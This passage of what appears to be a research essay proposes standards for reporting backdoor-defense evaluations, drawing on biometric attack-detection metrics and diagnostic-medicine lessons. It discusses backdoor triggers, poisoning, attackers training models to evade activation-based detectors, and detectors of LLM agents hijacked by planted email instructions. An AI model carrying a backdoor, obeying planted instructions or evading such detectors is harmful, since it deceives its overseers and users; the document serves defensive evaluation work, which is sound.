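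$$\text{APCER}_{AP} = \max_{s \in S_{AP}} \text{APCER}_s$$

A tester can thus report one worst result for attacks that an amateur could make at home and another for attacks that need an expert.

The standard's introduction illustrates the choice with two detectors and ten species. One detector catches every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, so it catches 90 per cent overall. The other catches 85 per cent of the attacks from each species. As in the earlier argument for the worst-case ASR, ISO judges the first detector worse for security unless something else keeps attackers from using the tenth species.

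### What became of the averaged error rate

Researchers used to combine the two error rates into an average classification error rate (ACER):

$$\text{ACER} = \frac{\text{APCER} + \text{BPCER}}{2}$$

ISO deprecated it in the standard's 2017 edition. Researchers still report it, as *Diff-IrisPAD* (2026) does for comparison with earlier work. Das, McGrath and colleagues (2020), in *Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris)*, mention the deprecation without giving ISO's reason, but an invented example shows two good ones. Suppose a detector wrongly rejects 20 of 1,000 genuine users, a BPCER of 2 per cent, and has these results on attacks:

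| Species | Attacks tested | Attacks missed | APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Video on a tablet | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| Silicone mask | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All attacks together | 2,000 | 68 | 3.4% |

ACER is 2.7 per cent when the APCER is computed over all attacks together, even though someone with a mask gets past the detector two times in five. It is 8.2 per cent with the plain mean of the three species' rates, and 21 per cent with the worst species' rate. All three versions follow the formula, so ACERs from different papers may not be comparable. *Unseen Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2019) uses the worst species, whereas the organisers of a 2021 face competition ranked teams by ACER over all test samples, according to *Review of Face Presentation Attack Detection Competitions* (2021).

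The other problem is that ACER, like DER, lets a low rate of one kind of error offset a high rate of another. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* describes a test for the US Department of Homeland Security with separate limits for the two errors. One system missed no attacks but failed because it rejected about 6 per cent of genuine users, above the limit of 5 per cent. Another passed, though it rejected 4.8 per cent of genuine users and missed 3.3 per cent of attacks. ACER would rank the failed system ahead of the one that passed, at about 3 per cent against 4 per cent. The separate limits also showed that the industry was weak at detecting attacks. Of 12 systems that need no action from the user, eight met the limit for genuine users and only one met the limit for attacks.

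Das and colleagues give a real example of a good average score that hides poor detection of one species of attack. They tested nine iris algorithms on 5,331 live images and 7,101 attack images of five species. The table shows results for two baseline algorithms from Michigan State University (MSU) and the two leading competition entries.

| Algorithm | ACER (%) | APCER, all attacks (%) | APCER, worst species (%) | BPCER (%) |
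|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSU 1 | 2.61 | 4.67 | 23.45 (eye shown on a screen) | 0.56 |
| MSU 2 | 2.18 | 2.76 | 3.85 (textured contact lens) | 1.61 |
| USACH/TOC | 29.78 | 59.10 | 86.10 (eye of a dead person) | 0.46 |
| Fraunhofer IGD | 30.14 | 48.68 | 72.80 (textured contact lens) | 11.59 |

The two MSU algorithms have similar ACERs, but MSU 1 missed almost a quarter of the attacks that used a screen. Only 81 of the 7,101 attack images came from screen attacks, while 4,336 showed contact lenses. If MSU 1 had missed all 81, its ACER would have risen only to about 3.05 per cent.

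The choice of average also decided who won the competition. USACH/TOC won by 0.36 points, but Fraunhofer IGD would have won, with 42.2 per cent against 43.3, if the organisers had put the worst species into the ACER formula. Das and colleagues knew that ISO recommends the maximum for testing complete systems. They kept the average for consistency with earlier competitions and to credit the detection of every kind of attack, which is a reasonable aim for a research contest but less helpful to someone buying an iris scanner.

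The 2023 edition of the ISO standard does add a combined measure for complete systems, the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate. It is the share of impostor attacks of one species that the system accepts, plus the share of genuine users it rejects, both at a fixed threshold. NIST's *Presentation Attack Detection Standards Update* describes it as reflecting the trade-off between matching faces and detecting attacks. A system that stops every attack by rejecting everyone scores 100 per cent, so its score shows that it is useless. But a system that accepts 2 per cent of attacks and rejects 10 per cent of genuine users gets the same total as one with those rates reversed, so readers still need both rates.

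### NIST's results by type of attack

NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE)* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers for detecting attacks on face recognition, using hidden images. For each type of attack, NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that it flagged 1 per cent of 21,218 genuine images, then measured how many attacks it missed. These are the percentages of impersonation attacks that three strong algorithms missed. "Or more" marks an algorithm outside the ten best on that attack.

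| Attack | Images | ID R&D | CyberLink | Kakao Brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo or tablet held to the camera | 1,417 | 0 | 0.8 or more | 0.1 |
| The same, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5 | 6 or more | 3.1 |
| Silicone mask | 207 | 2 | 1 | 6 or more |
| Type 1 | 1,119 | 10 | 18 | 7 |
| Type 4 | 619 | 42 | 13 | 59 or more |
| Type 7 | 4,573 | 42 | 1.2 | 6 |

No algorithm is best on every type of attack. ID R&D's algorithm would look perfect in a test limited to photos and tablets, yet it missed 42 per cent of the attacks of types 4 and 7. Its mean error is 16 per cent if each type counts equally and 25 per cent if each image counts equally. The second figure is higher because NIST happened to have many images of type 7.

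Ngan and colleagues did not say what types 1, 4 and 7 are, although all the attacks are publicly documented. They named only the types that several developers' algorithms detect well, to discourage developers from tuning their products to the test. A buyer can therefore see that a product has a serious weakness but can't check whether the attack matters where they plan to use the product.

They also report the share of genuine users that an algorithm rejects when it misses only 1 per cent of attacks. This measure uses a separate threshold for each type of attack, but a working system has only one. To miss no more than 1 per cent of any type, ID R&D's algorithm would need the strictest of its six thresholds, the one for type 4, at which it rejects 39.5 per cent of genuine users. For photos and tablets alone, the share rejected is close to zero.

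NIST's face-recognition tests also fix one error rate and measure the other. The main danger there is a false match, in which the software mistakes one person for another. The testers set a very low false match rate and report how often the software fails to recognise the right person at that setting. These tests can't replace tests against attacks, because the people in them show their own faces and don't try to deceive the software.

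### Curves that show both errors

A single operating point suits only operators with the same priorities. An airport gate handles many honest travellers, so its operator may fix BPCER at 1 per cent and accept some missed attacks. A bank may instead limit missed attacks and accept more rejected customers.

A detection error trade-off (DET) curve covers both cases by plotting APCER against BPCER at every threshold. It contains the same information as an ROC curve, but both axes show errors, so a better detector's curve lies nearer the bottom left corner. Ngan and colleagues show one with logarithmic axes, which Carlini and colleagues also recommend for ROC curves. Each kind of attack needs its own curve, because a single curve for all attacks would again average over them.

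Many papers reduce the DET curve to its equal error rate, the point where the two error rates are the same, but this can also mislead. *A Systematic Failure Analysis of Vision Foundation Models* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports on iris attack detectors trained on near-infrared images and tested in visible light. One detector had an equal error rate of 18 per cent, much better than most of the others, but at the threshold where it missed 5 per cent of attacks, it rejected nearly all genuine users.

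### A limit that every species must meet

Certification schemes use these rates to decide whether to certify a product. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets the rules for one such scheme, run by the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for signing in without passwords. An accredited laboratory chooses 14 species, six at an easier level and eight at a harder one, and must tailor four of the harder species to the product's technology. It makes one object of each species for each of 15 test subjects and tries every object ten times, for a total of 150 attempts per species and 2,100 overall.

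For software that compares a selfie with an identity document, the limit is 7 per cent for each species, or 10 accepted attacks out of 150. A second limit of 4 per cent applies to all the attempts together, or 84 out of 2,100. A product that accepted 10 attacks of every species would meet the first limit but fail the second, with 140 accepted attacks in total. The scheme therefore limits both the maximum and the mean, so a low mean can't make up for a species that exceeds its limit. Phone sensors and similar components have only the per-species limit, which is 7 or 15 per cent depending on the level of certification.

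Earlier drafts were less strict. In 2018, one attack species at each level could exceed the usual 20 per cent limit as long as it stayed below 50 per cent.

A product whose true acceptance rate is below the 7 per cent limit for every species can still fail by bad luck, because it has 14 chances to do so. If its true rate were 5 per cent for each species and all attempts were independent, it would stay within the limit on all 14 only about one time in seven. At a true rate of 3 per cent, it would do so more than nine times in ten. FIDO Alliance therefore expects vendors to aim well below the limit.

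### What a pass leaves open

The sample for each species is small. If the 150 attempts were independent, ten accepted attacks would be compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 12 per cent. They aren't independent, because the laboratory uses each of the 15 objects ten times. In the extreme case, one object always works and the others never do. The product then passes, but one working object in 15 is compatible with a true share of working objects as high as 30 per cent.

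NIST's test has the same difficulty with rare attacks. The best algorithm missed none of the 207 silicone-mask images, and the published margin of error is zero. NIST calculates its margins by resampling the observed scores, which can't produce a miss if there were none in the original data. By the rule for zero errors given earlier, the true miss rate could be as high as about 1.4 per cent, or higher if the images show only a few different masks.

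In a simulated online identity check, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) found that commercial detectors performed significantly worse in low light or when the software took the picture automatically.

The largest gap is untested attacks. ISO notes that fingerprint attackers could make tens of thousands of species of attack instrument from existing materials, and that error rates measured on one set of species may not hold for another. Even a known species may succeed more often when a more skilled attacker uses it, so a measured attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) above zero proves only that the attack can work.

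Anand and colleagues trained a classifier on each of five general-purpose image networks to recognise three kinds of abnormal iris image, then tested it on a fourth. When the fourth kind was textured contact lenses, the equal error rate was typically close to 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. Performance on images from an unfamiliar source was often much better. One adapted network had an equal error rate of 1.8 per cent on a collection absent from its training data, because that data included the same kinds of attack from other collections. Detectors designed specifically for irises may generalise better, but the best entry in the LivDet-Iris competition still missed 15 per cent of attacks in 2017 and 59 per cent in 2020, when the organisers added three new kinds of attack and supplied no training set.

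Biometric researchers do not always follow their field's advice. *VISER* (2026) fixes BPCER at 1 per cent, as NIST does, but then ranks methods by their average APCER over all attack types.

### Where backdoors differ

Biometrics defines a species by how someone makes the object, which a laboratory can write down. Deciding what should define a species of backdoor is harder. Grouping backdoors by trigger would put a rare word in one species and an unusual sentence structure in another. But Yan and colleagues found that the way an attacker trains the model can determine whether a detector catches the backdoor, even when the trigger stays the same. Poisoning rate, network architecture and the attacker's target class can also change the result. Treating each combination as a species would create far too many to test, but grouping by trigger alone could put backdoors that a detector always catches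 in the same species as backdoors it always misses, making that species' APCER another misleading average.

Biometrics has a milder version of this problem. In NIST's test, one algorithm went from missing no attacks to missing 6 per cent or more when the images were zoomed in enough to cut out the edges of the photo or tablet and the attacker's hands. NIST reports results for the zoomed images separately, but nobody could have known in advance that this would be necessary.

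Attacks on biometric sensors also take more work to vary than backdoors do. Someone has to make each mask or fake finger by hand, which limits how many an attacker can try, while a backdoor attacker can produce variants with software and run a published detector on each. The standard covers only attacks at the sensor, and both NIST's test and the FIDO limits on species leave out injection attacks, in which someone feeds a fake image directly into the software. Injection attacks are in some ways closer to backdoors than a photo held up to a camera is. Software also makes testing easier, since a laboratory can rerun stored backdoors automatically, whereas ISO warns that automated testing is often not an option for biometric sensors.

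Finally, a person wearing a mask does not change the detector. Many backdoor detectors, however, use the internal activations of a model that the attacker may have trained. The attacker can train that model to make triggered inputs look ordinary, as in the third model that Keenan and colleagues tested. Such a detector's error rate on one model may therefore not hold for another, even with the same trigger.

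## What has diagnostic medicine learned about reporting a test's accuracy?

Feinstein, in *On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests*, credits Yerushalmy with introducing the terms sensitivity and specificity in 1947, before signal detection theory existed. Sensitivity is the TPR, and specificity is 1 minus the FPR. In the 1960s the radiologist Lee Lusted brought ROC analysis to the reading of X-rays, where it separates radiologists' skill from their readiness to report tumours. Medical researchers have since tracked the results of many tests with good published scores after hospitals began using them, which backdoor researchers have rarely been able to do with defenses.

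### Patients who are easy to diagnose

In 1978 Ransohoff and Feinstein explained how a test can do well in a study and then disappoint. If researchers try it on too narrow a range of patients, it may seem better than it is at both confirming and ruling out a disease. This problem is now called spectrum bias. Their examples were the carcinoembryonic antigen test, a blood test for cancer, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test, used to look for bacterial infection. Both had inspired optimism at first and disillusionment later.

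Suppose a test for bowel cancer catches 95 per cent of advanced cancers and 40 per cent of early ones. It wrongly flags 2 per cent of healthy people and 25 per cent of people with other bowel diseases. In a study where 90 per cent of the cancers are advanced and the comparison group is healthy volunteers, the TPR is 89.5 per cent and the FPR 2 per cent. In a clinic where 30 per cent of the cancers are advanced and half of the patients without cancer have another bowel disease, the TPR is 56.5 per cent and the FPR 13.5 per cent.

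Both rates therefore depend on which cases are tested. A reader who combines published rates with a local base rate assumes that the local cases are about as difficult as the cases behind the published rates.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, show how large the effect can be. They tested software that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At one threshold, its FPR was 0.8 per cent among patients under 34 and 32 per cent among those over 69. Its AUROC was 0.87 in the younger group and 0.75 in the older. The AUROC for all ages together was 0.86, even though more than half of the sepsis cases were in the oldest group. The combined figure is that high partly because it includes comparisons of old patients who had sepsis with young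 patients who did not.

Spectrum bias is a particular risk when researchers recruit ill and well people separately. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that such studies tend to include people whose condition is more clear-cut than in practice. Backdoor benchmarks usually have this design, because the testers make the backdoored models and train the clean ones separately. TrojAI's backdoors nearly always worked, and its clean models were unusually accurate and robust, so the benchmark resembled a study that compares patients with advanced cancer to healthy volunteers.

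A doctor can guess that early cancers will be harder to find, but the difficult cases are less obvious with backdoors. In Yan and colleagues' tests, both gentler and more aggressive training made backdoors harder to detect on average.

### The chest drain

Testing on a broad range of patients doesn't help if the researchers report only one figure for all of them. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a neural network that checks chest X-rays for 14 conditions. One is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which can be fatal without treatment. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out and is easy to see on an X-ray.

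A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain, and then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether it had a drain.

| Collapsed lungs | Share of cases (%) | AUROC | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 80 | 0.94 | 90 |
| Without a chest drain | 20 | 0.77 | 60 |
| All | 100 | 0.87 | – |

The network seems to have learned, in part, to recognise the treatment. It was weakest on untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. Untreated cases are rarer, which explains some of the gap in precision but does not affect AUROC.

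Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for cases where a class contains distinct, unlabelled groups and the largest group dominates the score. They found it even in a hip fracture detector with an AUROC of 0.994. The detector's TPR was 98.1 per cent overall but 90 per cent for subtle fractures, which made up 6 per cent of the cases.

Some such gaps are harmless. A network that sorted X-rays of limbs into normal and abnormal had an AUROC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues think this gap is unlikely to matter to patients, because the disease is rarely an important or unexpected finding. The network had also learned from poor labels, which missed 40 per cent of those cases.

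A tester can look for hidden groups by listing them in advance, having an expert inspect the errors, or using software to cluster the cases. A list leaves out any group the tester didn't think of, and inspection depends on the expert noticing a pattern. Clustering worked well on the collapsed-lung cases. In a cluster with many errors, 17 per cent of the cases had drains, compared with 84 per cent in a cluster with few errors. Clustering barely separated the groups on the limb X-rays.

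The problem remains open. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the groups on which a system fails do not always match the patient information that developers have. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that clustering usually relies on a network's internal representation of each image. Training tends to remove irrelevant variation between images from that representation, so it may no longer contain the difference that explains the errors.

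Backdoor testers have an advantage here because they know each model's trigger, architecture and poisoning rate. But they can break results down only by properties they thought to vary or record. A benchmark that used one typical training intensity, for example, could not have revealed the effect that Yan and colleagues found by varying it.

### An alert system in use

The sepsis software that Tuttle and colleagues tested is the second version of a product from Epic Systems, a supplier of medical-records software. Epic released the original in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. It calculated a score for each patient every 15 minutes. Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked it against 38,455 stays at their own hospital. Its AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, their published figures give these counts:

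| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| Stays without sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |

The TPR was 33 per cent, the FPR 17 per cent and the precision 12 per cent. For an AUROC of 0.63, the equal-spread formula predicts a TPR of about 32 per cent at that FPR, so the AUROC reflected fairly well how weak the system was. But it could not measure what the alerts added to ordinary care. Doctors had already given antibiotics in time to all but 183 of the 843 patients, so staff would have had to respond to alerts in 38 hospital stays to help one of those 183.

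*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports that Epic disputed the study and said a higher threshold would reduce false positives. It would, but the system would then miss even more cases than the 67 per cent it already missed. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (University of Michigan), one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition based on billing codes, which the researcher considers too imprecise.

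Later tests supported the lower figure. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled AUROC of 0.65, compared with Epic's own range of 0.76 to 0.83. Results also varied between hospitals, which is another example of spectrum bias. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes worse performance at hospitals where patients had more sepsis, more cancer and more illnesses at once.

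Some of the system's apparent accuracy also came from the doctors, because an order for antibiotics, like a chest drain, shows that a doctor already suspects the disease. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the system was no more accurate than a coin toss on data recorded before patients had received tests or treatment.

The second version is better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, after each system had tuned it to its own patients. They set each system's threshold to give a TPR of 60 per cent.

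| Health system | AUROC | Threshold | FPR (%) | Visits with sepsis (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 17 | 4.1 | 13 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 12 | 6.4 | 26 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 6 | 3.5 | 25 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 4 | 1.8 | 20 |

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a larger share of Oregon's alerts were correct because sepsis was more than three times as common there. The thresholds also ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different TPR.

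Even the 60 per cent leaves out some patients. The software gives unreliable scores in the first hour if a blood count isn't available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the TPR there falls from 60 to 42 per cent. Begg and McNeil (1988) had listed omitting uninterpretable results among the biases that distort studies of radiologic tests. The same problem arises when a backdoor detector crashes or runs out of time on some models.

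The AUROC also depends on what the tester counts as one case. Tuttle and colleagues first used a common method that gives each hospital stay a single score. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for other patients it was the highest at any time. The AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. They then assessed the predictions hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The average AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. It fell further, to 0.53, when they simulated muting the system for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do.

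The hourly method also has problems, since its result depends on the chosen time window. Tuttle and colleagues also used a version not tuned to local patients. The corresponding drop was smaller in Wong and colleagues' tuned systems, to between 0.75 and 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours.

### Counting benefits and harms

Vickers and Elkin introduced decision-curve analysis in 2006 to determine whether a doctor does better by using a test than by ignoring it, which neither AUROC nor an operating point shows. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains the method using prostate biopsies as an example.

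It starts from the threshold probability, $p_t$, the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor would act. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a $p_t$ of 10 per cent. That doctor accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, so each unnecessary biopsy cancels a ninth of the benefit of finding one. With base rate $\pi$,

$$\text{net benefit} = \pi\,\text{TPR} - (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}\,\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

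Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient. A net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding seven cancers in every 100 patients with no unnecessary biopsies.

In an invented group of 1,000 patients, 100 have cancer, and two tests each answer yes or no. Test A finds 95 of the cancers and wrongly flags 360 of the 900 patients without cancer. Test B finds 70 and wrongly flags 45. The AUROC of a yes-or-no test is the average of its TPR and 1 minus its FPR, which is 0.775 for A and 0.825 for B. The table shows net benefit per 1,000 patients.

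| Threshold probability | Unnecessary biopsies accepted per cancer | Test A | Test B | Biopsy everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 76 | 68 | 53 |
| 10% | 9 | 55 | 65 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 5 | 59 | −125 |

Test B has the higher AUROC, but it is the worse test at a threshold of 5 per cent. Test A finds 25 more cancers and leads to 315 more unnecessary biopsies, or 12.6 for each extra cancer. A doctor who would accept more than 12.6 unnecessary biopsies to find one more cancer should choose A, and otherwise B. A decision curve plots each test's net benefit over the range of reasonable thresholds.

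F1 is also higher for B, at 0.65 against 0.34, whatever the doctor's threshold. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) reports the same conflict in a cancer-detection scenario. F1 was highest for a test with few false positives, while net benefit was highest for the test that missed the fewest cancers.

Comparing two tests with treating everyone can show that neither is worth using. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) describes two models for predicting prostate cancer, with AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.61. Neither was better than biopsying every man with a raised blood marker unless the threshold probability was above 30 per cent, and few men would wait for a risk that high before having a biopsy.

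They also argue against requiring a statistically significant gain in net benefit. In their example, a model tested on 600 patients would spare 9 in 100 a biopsy at a threshold of 10 per cent, but the confidence interval includes the possibility of harm. They recommend using the better option on present evidence, because a doctor has to make a decision for today's patient, and collecting more data if the doubt is serious. The same reasoning applies to someone who must choose a backdoor defense today. It does not apply to a researcher claiming that one defense is better than another, because the researcher can wait for more runs.

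### What AUROC's defenders say

Some of the same statisticians defend AUROC. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reviewed 32 measures in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* and saw no grounds for calling AUROC misleading when a disease is rare. AUROC was never meant to reflect how harmful errors are, and the rarity of a disease doesn't determine that harm.

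They are more critical of the usual replacements. The area under the precision-recall curve depends on the base rate and ignores true negatives, which matter to a patient spared an operation. Of the 32 measures, only F1 failed both of their criteria. They also reject partial AUROC, because the lowest acceptable TPR or the highest acceptable FPR depends on the base rate and on the other error rate.

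That last objection also applies to reporting the TPR at an FPR of 1 per cent merely because other papers do. It is weaker when the FPR limit comes from a practical constraint, such as the number of alerts that staff can check in a day.

They do not defend reporting AUROC alone. They say no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful, and recommend reporting three things with it: a plot of predicted against observed risk, a plot of the scores of people with and without the disease, and a measure of usefulness such as net benefit.

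In one example, a model for judging ovarian tumours before surgery had an AUROC of 0.91 on 894 women, but 23 per cent more tumours were malignant than it had predicted. AUROC does not detect this kind of error because it does not depend on the scale of the predictions. The model was still worth using to select women for advanced surgery if their predicted risk was at least 10 per cent. Its net benefit at that threshold was 0.443, compared with 0.428 for advanced surgery on everyone. The difference is equivalent to sparing about 13 women in 100 unnecessary advanced surgery without missing any more cancers.

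### Do reporting guidelines work?

Medical researchers have turned many of these lessons into checklists, including STARD 2015, which has 30 items for studies of diagnostic accuracy. *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* explains that under STARD, authors have to define the test and the method that establishes who has the disease, give the timing of both, and account for every patient, preferably in a flow diagram. Authors also have to report the threshold and whether they chose it in advance, how severe the disease was in patients who had it, a full table of test results against true diagnoses, and confidence intervals.

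TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers prediction models, including those built with machine learning. Among other things, it requires researchers to justify their sample size, report on fairness between groups of patients, and state whether the code and study protocol are available.

Papers on backdoors and anomalies often leave out the equivalent information. Several discussed earlier report the best result over all thresholds, so their authors chose the threshold after seeing the answers. An average ASR without the undefended rates does not show how strong the attacks were, and attack strength is the counterpart of disease severity. Few papers explain their choice of how many models to test.

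Publishing a checklist has not been enough to change medical papers. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a September 2026 review of joint replacement research, describes the most direct evidence. Singh and colleagues checked abstracts from two 18-month periods against four TRIPOD+AI criteria, and no abstract met all four. Nearly all named a performance measure, but fewer than one in five gave an estimate with a confidence interval. That share did not rise between the periods, and fewer abstracts in the later period gave the number of participants. Abstracts are short, though, so the full papers may have reported more.

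Other reviews measure compliance at a single point in time, so they show which items authors skip but not whether a guideline changed compliance. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, from June 2026, covers 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care. An AUROC was available for 64, but only 38 reported whether the predicted risks were accurate and 37 assessed clinical usefulness. Three tested their model on new patients as they arrived. In May, *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* found that, of nine studies, one fully reported how it had dealt with fairness and two had registered protocols.

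An overall compliance rate, like any other average, can mislead. In March 2026, *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection* reported 78.7 per cent overall compliance with TRIPOD, the earlier guideline, among the studies it reviewed. All of them described their setting and patients, but only 17.5 per cent reported a sample-size calculation.

*Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, from February, found much lower rates of adherence, 38 per cent to TRIPOD for conventional models and 28 per cent to TRIPOD+AI for machine learning models. Many of the COVID-19 models probably predate TRIPOD+AI, so their reports could not have followed it, and the two checklists have different requirements. These reviews give little reason to expect a voluntary checklist for backdoor defenses to change much by itself, though they don't show that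 guidelines are useless, since papers might have been worse without them.

### Diseases do not study the test

Whether a collapsed lung has been treated with a chest drain doesn't depend on what the network can detect, so a hospital can weight the network's results by the share of its patients who are untreated. An attacker who could choose the cases would choose only untreated ones, so only the AUROC of 0.77 would matter.

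Medicine's main remedy for spectrum bias is to test everyone who arrives at a clinic with suspicious symptoms. Backdoor researchers can similarly run a detector on a consecutive sample of the models that people upload to a repository, or of the inputs that a service receives. Nearly all of the sample is probably clean, so the fraction flagged is a realistic estimate of the FPR. Researchers have no equivalent sample for estimating the TPR, because few attacks in the wild are known and future attackers may not resemble past ones.

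Calculating net benefit also requires a base rate, which a hospital can measure but a defender usually has to guess. The result may not stay valid, because an attacker who learns of a new threshold can adjust the backdoor until its score falls just below it, whereas infections don't change when a hospital changes its alert threshold.

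## What should a report on a defense contain?

The most relevant existing advice on what backdoor papers should report comes from Abad and colleagues, who drew eleven recommendations from their survey and experiments. The standard proposed below keeps or sharpens nine of them, omits two and adds several others. No journal or benchmark has adopted this standard, and nobody has tested whether it would improve papers.

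| Recommendation from Abad and colleagues | In the proposed standard |
|---|---|
| Publish the source code | Kept, with raw scores added |
| Study more defenses that act before or during training | Omitted, because it concerns what to build |
| Choose varied data, networks and attacks over many similar ones | Sharpened: authors also explain how they chose the attacks |
| Combine general defenses with specialised ones | Omitted, because it concerns what to build |
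| Include attacks that hide in different ways | Kept |
| Report running time, with and without the defense | Kept, with crashes and timeouts added |
| Report what the defense does when there is no backdoor | Sharpened: a never-poisoned twin in the fuller version |
| Test simple attacks, worst cases and adaptive attackers | Sharpened: a result for every attack, and the adaptive attacker's budget |
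| Tune and validate on several datasets | Sharpened: authors fix all settings before the test |
| Repeat runs and report the spread | Sharpened: an interval for each main rate |
| Agree on standard protocols | Kept, as the purpose of the proposal |

None of the eleven mentions a detector's threshold, the expected number of false alarms or the losses in individual classes. None requires authors to state their threat model either, although Abad and colleagues criticise unrealistic threat models elsewhere in the paper.

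### The proposed form

Authors could meet most of the minimum with results they already have. The fuller version is for defenses that someone intends to deploy.

| Item | Minimum | Fuller version |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and the defender's clean data | Also the attackers that the defense is not meant to stop |
| Choice of attacks | The rule for choosing them, and each attack's ASR with no defense | Some attacks that an outsider chose and the developers had not seen |
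| Results by attack | One row per attack, then the mean, worst case and tail average | Separate rows for each architecture and poisoning rate, and fresh runs of the worst attack |
| Detectors: errors | A threshold fixed before testing, TPR at FPRs of 1 and 0.1 per cent, numbers of clean and triggered cases, 95 per cent intervals | An ROC curve for each attack, and the FPR for each kind of clean input |
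| Detectors: alarms | Real and false alarms at one stated base rate | A range of base rates, or net benefit |
| Repairs: damage | Overall accuracy, worst-class loss and the mean loss over the worst 20 per cent of classes | The loss for every class, with the worst one confirmed on separate test images |
| Adaptive test | One attack designed against the defense, with the attacker's knowledge and budget | Several attackers, with their failed attempts |
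| No backdoor | Results on at least one clean model | A never-poisoned twin for each backdoored model |
| Practical limits | Running time, crashes and timeouts | Memory use and hardware |
| Release | Code, and a score for every test case | The same in a shared format, with all settings |

Developers of whole-model detectors rarely have enough clean models to test very low false positive rates (FPRs). They would instead report the counts and the lowest FPR their sample can support.

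### Describing the attacker and the attacks

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for defenses against altered inputs, recommends stating the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Papers on repairs should also state how much clean data the defender has. Xu and colleagues found that fine-pruning a model with no backdoor lowered its accuracy by 3.79 points with 1 per cent of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it. The accuracy losses in two papers are therefore not comparable if either paper omits the amount of clean data.

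A report should describe the traces each attack leaves, because ten attacks that leave the same kind of trace may test a defense little better than one. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), a study of how well backdoors hide, offers a template for describing attacks. The template lists the threat model, poisoning rate, clean accuracy and attack success rate, then measurements of the traces left in the image, in the model's internal features and in its weights. Only 9 of the 183 papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed reported any such measurement. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) also recommends testing several trigger strengths and poisoning rates.

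The form gives each attack its own row, following ISO's rule for biometric attacks. It also includes a mean and a tail average because the maximum alone doesn't show how many attacks get past the defense.

### Thresholds and false alarms

The closest existing checklist for detectors is in Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki's *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026). They tested software that reads an AI agent's action log and flags agents that have followed malicious instructions planted in, for example, an email. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2 per cent of the logs came from hijacked agents, it would raise 12.2 false alarms for every correct one at its preset threshold.

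Even that ratio depends on which harmless logs are in the test. The detector's precision was 7.6 per cent on the full mix, 11.7 per cent when all the harmless logs were ordinary and 3.9 per cent when they all resembled attacks. Abbasi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both precision at a stated base rate and the FPR for each kind of harmless case. In the eleven earlier evaluations they audited, attacks or other anomalies made up 16 to 86 per cent of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share.

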